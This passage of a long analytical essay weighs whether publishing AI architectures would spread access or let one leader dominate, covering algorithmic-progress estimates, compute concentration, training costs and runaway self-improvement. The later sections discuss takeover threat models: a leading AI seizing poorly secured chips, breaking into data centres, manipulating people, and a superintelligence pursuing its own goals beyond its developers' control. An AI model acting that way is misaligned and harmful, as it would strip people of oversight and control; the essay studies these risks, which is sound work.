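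At budgets of around 10²² operations, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 6.6-fold and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352-fold. Much of that fiftyfold disagreement may come from how progress is counted, as Byrnes (2026) explained in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times greater at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a method that assumes equal gains at every scale would report a further tenfold algorithmic improvement during those seven years, even if nobody had invented anything and developers had only run the same design on more chips.

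Ho and colleagues had warned that they never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, and that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique. They also tried versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted new data nearly as well. So they couldn't clearly tell from their data whether an improvement helps everyone equally or favours large budgets.

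If most of the measured progress came from running one architecture at ever larger sizes, a developer whose fixed budget couldn't cover those sizes missed most of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over ten years, while chips improved about 32-fold. Developers at the frontier got a thousands-fold improvement.

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction to the recipe, better learning algorithms have probably contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says that he is no expert and wrote the essay quickly. He also doubts a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that algorithms now improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and ends up using 40% of their capacity instead of 60%. Getting back to 60% is valuable,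 but recording it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the extra chips counts the same progress twice. Such work also tends to fit one company's hardware, so publishing it would help a university less than publishing an architecture would.

Training a small model has still become much cheaper. Byrnes cites nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that training nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering optimisations, which would mean that data helped small developers more than any change to the design did.

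The researcher Beren Millidge had argued in the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that people mistake improvements in data for improvements in algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. Newer data and recipes together improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year.

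Architecture still matters despite these figures. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models don't save compute. Instead, they stop training from collapsing at large sizes or keep memory from running out, which lets developers use budgets that would otherwise have been useless. These changes mainly benefit developers who have such budgets. The experiment also began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the largest architectural gain.

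Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is about tenfold a year, including the training that follows the initial text prediction. This is much faster than any of these estimates, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho accepts that better data and scale-dependent designs both explain a good part of the older estimates. One reason not to rely on scale-dependence alone is that models improved in the previous year without much growth in training compute.

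The spread between these estimates matters a great deal to a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, who has to wait for a tenfold gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Wait for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All training, including data | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, including data | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
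| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, at small scale | 1.57 times | 5 years |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since the transformer | Up to 1.3 times | 9 years or more |

Cheaper chips would shorten every wait in the table, and the rows measure different things, so they aren't competing estimates of the same quantity. Still, the length of the wait matters. If it were one year, a public architecture would soon give a university or a medium-sized country something close to what the leaders had the year before. If it were five, the leaders would have five years to use a capability that nobody else could afford to build.

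### Architectures tested in 2026

The transformer might be a poor guide to the next architecture. Careful comparisons of newer designs suggest gains far smaller than those from a tenfold difference in budget.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, reported one of the largest. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a modern recurrent design, which carries a compact memory forward through the text as an LSTM does. They kept almost everything else the same and trained the hybrid on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Those savings are equivalent to cutting training compute by factors of about 1.5 and 2.

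In smaller controlled experiments, the hybrid again needed fewer tokens than the transformer. If the saving were the same at every size, as in the simple model of Pilz and colleagues, a 10-to-1 gap would stay at 10 to 1 after everyone adopted the hybrid. If only the follower adopted it, the gap would still be at least 5 to 1.

Some newer designs seem to favour scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate training recipe for each architecture, so that no design would lose just because its settings were wrong. Some of the architectural changes improved the scaling exponent, and their compute savings over a standard transformer grew with scale. At 10²⁰ operations, the best variant matched a standard transformer trained with 1.55 times as much compute. Even if a developer with a tenth of that compute gained nothing from the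 change, a 10-to-1 gap would grow only to an effective 15.5 to 1.

Mixture-of-experts models may be a stronger case. They contain many specialised sub-networks but use only a few for each piece of text, so they can hold much more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of the rate conflict. One estimate is sevenfold at 10²² operations, and the other is twentyfold at only 10²⁰.

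None of these designs, once published, would let a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute overtake the leader, because the leader could adopt the design too. An architecture radically unlike the transformer could change that, and comparisons of existing designs cannot rule one out.

### Where extra compute stops paying

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spent a billion dollars on the problem now would gain nothing useful. Pilz and colleagues point out that a ceiling blocks the performance effect but not the access effect, so followers keep improving after the leader has stopped. The ceiling may be practical rather than technical, as when a voice control that has to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from understanding rare words.

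Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that something similar could happen to AI generally. They imagined a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training every year and a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader's advantage grows at first. But loss can't fall below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and as both models approach it, the leader's extra spending lowers loss by less and less. By their formula, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

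This is the best reply to the claim that compute decides, and it holds even though the leader's spending advantage grows forever. Its weak point is assuming that a small difference in loss makes only a small difference to what a model can do.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares those three authors, examined that assumption and found that whether it holds depends on what people value. On any measure with an upper limit, followers eventually converge with the leader, however much more the leader spends. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Both kinds of measure are common. A test score can't exceed 100%, but the length of the longest task that a model can complete has no obvious limit.

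Two models' error rates can converge while the lengths of the tasks they can finish diverge. If a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps will finish half of all tasks that are about 0.69/ε steps long. Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by 30%, which is about what the scaling law in *Meek Models* implies.

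| | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Follower's task length | Leader's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 in 1,000 | about 690 steps | about 990 steps |
| After a hundredfold improvement by both | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | about 69,000 steps | about 99,000 steps |

The difference in accuracy per step falls from 0.03 percentage points to 0.0003, which nobody would notice, while the difference in task length grows from about 300 steps to about 30,000. An employer who checks the work every few steps might as well use the cheaper model, but one who wants to hand over a whole project would pay for the better one. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent and models can correct some of them.

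Followers are at an even greater disadvantage in contests such as trading, litigation and some kinds of security work, where the reward goes to whoever is better, even if only slightly. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the highest-scoring model. A follower could be 99.9% as good as the leader and lose every time. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a supercomputer, but a stronger engine may still beat a weaker one.

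A ceiling therefore protects much better against dependence in everyday uses than against domination. A hospital that needs accurate transcripts will probably be able to get them from many suppliers or train its own model, but a state that fears another state's cyberweapons has no such assurance. Even if every model were equally good, large developers would still have the advantage of running more copies at once, and running them faster.

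The argument from compute would also fail if a new architecture gained little from scale. If ten times more compute reduced the remaining loss by 5% instead of 19%, a modest budget would buy nearly everything a huge one could, and publishing the design would achieve most of what its supporters hope. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would come close to this, since he thinks one gaming chip could train it. Tests of designs in 2026 found no evidence of such an architecture, but those designs were all fairly similar to the transformer.

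An improvement might help small budgets more than large ones. If it were worth a factor of 20 to the follower in the first example and only 2 to the leader, their tenfold gap would vanish. Filtering training data seems to work a little like this, because a small model has limited capacity and its developer has to be selective about what it learns. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Some older architectures, including the LSTM, can also be more efficient than the transformer at very small sizes. Distillation can cut costs too, but it requires a stronger model that somebody else has already built.

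The leader's budget may not keep growing either. Fogelson and colleagues note that developers can keep raising their spending exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough to pay for it. If customers stop paying extra for a slightly better model, the gap in compute could begin to close, whoever owns the architecture.

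## The case that the first strong system wins

If compute decides who leads, several rich developers could still remain evenly matched and keep one another in check. Some people think even this balance would not last, because a capable enough AI would improve itself or its successors so quickly that a lead of months, or even days, would be decisive. Rivals might then be unable to catch up even if they all had the same architecture.

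### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to go quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability while the rest of the world stayed much as it was.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign the brains that do the inventing. An AI that understood its own code could redesign itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next one. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists piled up uranium and graphite for weeks without starting a self-sustaining reaction. Then the pile became large enough for each fission to cause, on average, slightly more than one other, and the reaction grew by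 itself.

Suppose an improvement worth one unit lets the AI find another worth *k* units, which leads to another worth *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), which is 5 units when *k* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A project whose system reaches this threshold could therefore take off while a rival with a slightly worse system got only a modest boost.

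Hanson thought this overstated the importance of architecture. In his view, a mind is capable mainly because of its content, the huge store of facts, skills and detailed methods that many contributors build up over a long time. Innovators also trade and copy one another's innovations, so a project that trades with everyone should outgrow one that tries to make everything itself. Hanson imagined a company that promises to use its tools to make better tools until it dominates the economy. Investors would ask why its tools should improve faster than everyone else's put together, and he thought a lone AI project should face the same question.

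Yudkowsky replied that the AI systems of the time were too different to exchange what they had learned, and that a good enough learner would produce its own content. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, as support. The program learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that success at one narrow game is weak evidence of general ability.

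The language models built since then give each of them some support. The models get much of their ability from accumulated human writing, which fits Hanson's view, and developers constantly copy one another's methods. But a single, fairly simple architecture learns from all that writing, and its owner can train it on the world's content without sharing any discoveries in return. Hanson's argument depends on the leader continuing to trade, and a leader whose AI can do its own research has less reason to trade.

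Neither position offers much support for publishing the architecture. Hanson expects that no single project will dominate, but he thinks architecture matters relatively little, so in his view publishing it would do little to prevent domination. Yudkowsky agrees with many supporters of publication that the right design could make an enormous difference, but for that reason he expects the first project that gets it working to win.

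### Hardware overhang

A sudden rise is easier if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that enough hardware for advanced AI is already widespread when somebody finds the missing algorithm. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, and somebody finds a design ten years after people could first have afforded to run it, the same budget will buy about 29 times as much computation. The discoverers could then start with 29 copies of the system instead of one, or with a larger or faster version.

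Bostrom thought openness could help a small group capture the future in this situation. If researchers share everything they find, every group has all the necessary discoveries but the last, and if hardware is cheap, whoever makes that discovery can use it immediately. This would shift influence away from the existing distribution of wealth and power, which Bostrom had hoped openness would preserve.

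Most of the spare hardware would belong to others, though. If the small group published its design, the owners of large data centres could run it on a far greater scale. If it kept the design secret, it would have to rent, buy or steal chips. A small group could stay ahead only if its system became very powerful on a small budget before those owners learned how it worked.

### A simple core of intelligence

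In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that this could happen even without the AI rewriting itself. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, which he takes to run more or less the same learning algorithm. Evolution changed the brain's design relatively little after humans separated from chimpanzees, yet humans were able to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that nobody has found it yet, and that language models don't have it.

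He expects that once someone finds the architecture, AI will need very little further research and about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, over at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a forecast from 2025, puts the same step at millions of person-years of research, he says.

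Byrnes arrives at such a small number because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful quickly but then struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Developers would have to solve most of the hard problems before the system did anything impressive. After that, they could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster or make copies of it. If they got stuck, they could look for the ideas they were missing in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

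Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could afford to train the new AI, but he still thinks one system would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't think banning closed-source AI would prevent this. He argues that a ban would speed up the AI's rise, because everyone would be working from the same ideas, and that it would be nearly impossible to enforce against a small team with a few chips. The first system could also use its lead to get more chips, which would make it better at getting still more. In his view, a deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithms secret and use its lead to run safety tests. He thinks even that would gain only months.

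One reader objected that the first working version of a new kind of AI would be inefficient. The reader expected somebody to get it working first on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps combined with a language model. That system would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick development. The same reader thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet those models took years of work to reach their present level.

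The reader suggested that early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain to learn as much. Closing that gap would take three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the high estimate for language models in the last section, and nearly seven if it improved 2.8-fold a year. Until then, only developers with large clusters could build the best systems, so the argument from compute would apply again.

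Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing existing AI can't already do, so nobody would notice it until it was almost finished. Another reader doubted this, because evolution works in small steps and each part of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. A third reader answered that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place, even though the original inventors had improved it gradually.

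The first objection seems more likely to be right. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs with enormous profit potential rarely come out of nowhere. Well-funded companies are already searching for better designs, and they have the chips to try an inefficient one. But no one has built a brain-like AI, so the disagreement rests mostly on analogies.

### A head start when AI does the research

A lead could also compound without any new kind of AI. Language models already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that develop them. A company with a better model can do this research faster, which helps it build the next model sooner.

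Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower. While both work at the same steady pace, the gap between their models is three months of progress. The leader then builds a model that makes its research five times as fast. The follower needs three more months to build a model that good, and its own research speeds up only then. The table gives each developer's position in months of progress at the old pace, counted from the leader's position when its research speeds up.

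| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 12 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 15, if the leader returned to the old pace after month 12 | 63 | 60 | 3 |

The follower is never more than three months behind in calendar time, but by the third month the gap between the models is five times as large as before. If the leader's pace rose twentyfold instead, the gap would reach five years' worth of progress at the original pace.

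The last row shows one way for the gap to narrow. If the leader runs out of easy improvements and returns to the old pace, the follower keeps moving fast until it reaches the same point, and the gap shrinks to three months again. Diminishing returns matter so much to the argument because they can narrow the gap without stopping progress, as long as they slow the leader for long enough.

The follower could also speed up before its own models are good enough. If the leader sold access to its research model, or someone released an equally good one, the follower might start moving five times as fast after one month instead of three. The gap would then stop growing once it reached seven months. Hiring the leader's staff or training on its model's answers would help in much the same way.

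Publishing the original architecture wouldn't change these figures, because the follower in this example already has it. To change them, the leader would have to publish its new discoveries as it made them. At five times the old pace, a discovery published three months late is out of date by what used to be 15 months of progress.

The example also assumes that the follower eventually becomes as fast as the leader. If the follower had too little compute to exceed twice the old pace, the gap would grow by another three months' worth of progress every month for as long as the leader kept going.

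### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

In 2025 the evidence was still mixed. Early that year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with self-reported productivity figures.

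Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, as they would without AI. Anthropic's engineers were also writing eight times as many lines of code a day, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast.

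METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence by November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

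The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic removed most of what METR's researchers had found most informative.

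ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for removing it. It was commercially sensitive, and revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The company was withholding the knowledge that would help a follower most.

Rivals may also lack access to the best models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the gains came from unreleased models Anthropic had trained since the summer. Employees who used the most capable of these said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those impressions are roughly right, a rival renting the older model would get much less help.

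A comparison of released models can therefore miss a growing lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are included.

### The limit from experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this constraint to estimate how much AI must be helping. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at the usual rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra's own range is about two to three times.

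Improving efficiency takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, progress scales with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra tentatively estimates that the necessary increase is about tenfold by now. That is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day, which helps much more than hiring nine extra people per researcher.

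By the same calculation, a fivefold overall pace looks demanding. Efficiency would have to improve nine times as fast, which would take 81 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI might provide that labour, because a company can run many copies of a model at high speed. But the copies would use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Anthropic may already be getting around the limit by buying more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that growth reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula that fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

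software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a follower has the leader's architecture, equally good AI assistants and as many researchers, but a tenth of its research compute. By this formula, the follower's software would improve at about 35% of the leader's pace. To match that pace by adding labour alone, it would need 6.6 times as much labour as the leader. The example is plausible, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

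A shortage of experiment compute slows the leader, making it less likely to pull away suddenly, but it slows poorer followers more. An AI that could predict the results of experiments without running them would weaken both effects. METR's researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within 12 months, but they weren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

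### How likely a runaway is

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By that autumn, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026).

Patel's main reason is how fast AI has advanced in mathematics, from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours in 2026. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as answers, and AI has contributed less to the concepts. AI companies mostly want to know what makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test that directly. He therefore thinks that persistence and the ability to combine known ideas will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

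The transformer is one of his examples. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because several researchers had already recognised the value of attention. If AI can find such combinations, architectures will become easier to discover whether or not anyone publishes them. A company with many AI researchers might also find the next architecture before the public has learned to use the previous one.

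In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to two researchers who disagree. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research for long on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. He gives a 10–20% chance that the next three years will bring something like ten years of progress in six months, the twentyfold pace mentioned above. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

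Other sceptics point to diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the writer Ramez Naam's argument that each improvement in AI will speed up research by less than the one before. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but METR's findings have since weakened that point. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but found that each unit of it costs more than before. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would lower *k* in the reactor comparison.

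Several forecasters nevertheless moved in the other direction after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher long associated with predictions of gradual progress, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is extreme, but even Erdil's lower estimate implies perhaps a one-in-five chance of a runaway before 2029, which is too high to ignore when planning to prevent domination.

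Several developers could also reach a runaway within days of one another, in which case none would gain much of a lead. The forecasts above are more about how fast AI will improve than about how far apart the developers will be when it does.

### From a lead to domination

A large lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can turn better AI into money, chips, weapons or control of other people's computers before its rivals catch up. A system with a three-month lead might dominate its rivals if it could break into most of the world's data centres in a week, but it would not if it needed two years to build factories.

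Byrnes calls what such a system could seize "free energy", an idea he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. It includes unused opportunities for profit, poorly secured chips and people nobody has manipulated yet. The amount depends on how capable the system is. A computer network may be safe from every human attacker but wide open to something much more capable.

Christiano has suggested that trustworthy AI systems could use up this free energy first. They could repair software, take the profitable opportunities and bid up the price of chips, leaving less for a dangerous latecomer to exploit. Wide access could help because thousands of institutions with good AI could strengthen their own defences. This is the best reason to think that access limits domination even when the leader is well ahead. However, it requires working models to be widely available before the dangerous period begins, and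 access to an architecture alone wouldn't provide them.

Byrnes doubts that preparation would work. If AI improved from its present level to superintelligence in two or three large steps, or even five, he thinks at least one step would make the newest system strong enough to overpower everything built before it. Preparation would work better if the steps were small, because defenders could adjust to each one. The disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI capability would rise.

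The fifteen-month gap in the earlier example might not be enough for the leader to dominate. A government with nuclear weapons could still threaten the leader, and armies and power stations don't improve as fast as software. A gap of five years' worth of progress would be far more dangerous, especially if the leader could disable its rivals' computers. No one knows how large a gap would be enough, partly because that depends on how well the rivals have prepared.

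The winner might be the AI itself rather than its developer. Yudkowsky and Byrnes fear that the first superintelligence would pursue its own goals, and Kokotajlo expects people to lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially. In that case, the company that built the system would be as powerless as everyone else, whether or not it had published the design.

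## Who holds the compute and what frontier training costs

In 2017, Bostrom described compute as fairly widely distributed between countries, which was one reason he liked the idea of sharing algorithms. A published architecture would help many institutions if that is still true, but it would mainly help a few companies if they now control most of the chips.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate omits some owners, as well as chips smuggled into China. The share may also have changed since, because the stock of chips is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped as much computing power as 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

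The five owners use only part of this compute to build frontier models. They rent much of it to customers, and Google and Meta also need it to choose which adverts and posts people see. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very few chips and rent nearly all the compute they use, so a list of owners leaves them out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of use instead, counting research, training and running models for customers.

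| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

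The evidence for OpenAI's computing capacity is fairly good. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power capacity, and a separate calculation from its spending gives nearly the same number of chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure depends on a memo from its rival OpenAI that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Its chips may have been cheaper, or many of them may have arrived late in the year, but the memo could also be wrong. Outsiders don't know exactly how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

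Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. For these five developers:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Dividing 10,000 by 2,200 gives about 4.5, so compute is about as concentrated among the five firms as it would be among four or five firms of equal size. Even in the unlikely case that Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, the figure would be about 3.6.

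Several developers lead in compute, and none is far ahead of all the others. But the index measures only how compute is distributed among those five, so it would be the same no matter how many universities had no chips.

Compute owners also have some power over the developers who rent from them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, resell its models and offer competing ones; Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. SpaceX, which also develops its own models, rents a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. After the initial periods of that deal end in early 2027, either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of Anthropic's contracts with its other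 large suppliers are much harder to end.

### What a frontier developer pays for

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. It plans to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

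Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the order in the table may change.

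Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to a breakdown by Tom's Hardware. Most of it, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and serving free users cost at most $640 million.

Epoch AI similarly broke down all 2025 spending at Anthropic and at the two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

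| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu AI, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute to serve users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Anthropic's column comes from press reports, and its prospectus later gave a higher total of $12.65 billion. Staff made up 15% of costs at MiniMax and 23% at Zhipu AI. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so it was spending about $1.9 million per employee on compute each quarter.

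Research spending covers small experiments, large training runs that fail or disappoint, and the final run that produces the model customers use. A free architecture would spare a developer the experiments needed to find it. The developer would still have to find a training recipe, pay for failed runs, train the final model, hire staff and serve users. Leading developers would also get any savings from a more efficient design.

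No frontier developer publishes how much of its research compute goes on architecture. If architecture accounted for a third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion in research compute, a free design would have saved the company about $2 billion in six months, but it would still have needed nearly $7 billion of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent some of their research money on improving designs, so they might have spent less if the leading developers had published theirs.

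### The price of one training run

Developers rarely disclose what a single frontier training run costs, but OpenAI's spending suggests an upper limit. In 2025 it split its compute about equally between research and serving users, so research compute cost about $8 billion. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, all its final runs that year together cost less than about $4 billion.

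Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, well below that limit. Konwinski's figure of billions is also plausible if it includes the experiments.

Rental prices give another estimate. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s when it became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. Renting that many for 100 days would now cost:

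100,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2.74 ≈ $660 million

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then. A training run that filled today's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, for 100 days would cost nearly $8 billion at the same price. A real run would probably cost less, because newer chips do the same work for less money and a developer may not use the whole site for one model.

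### Renting and falling prices

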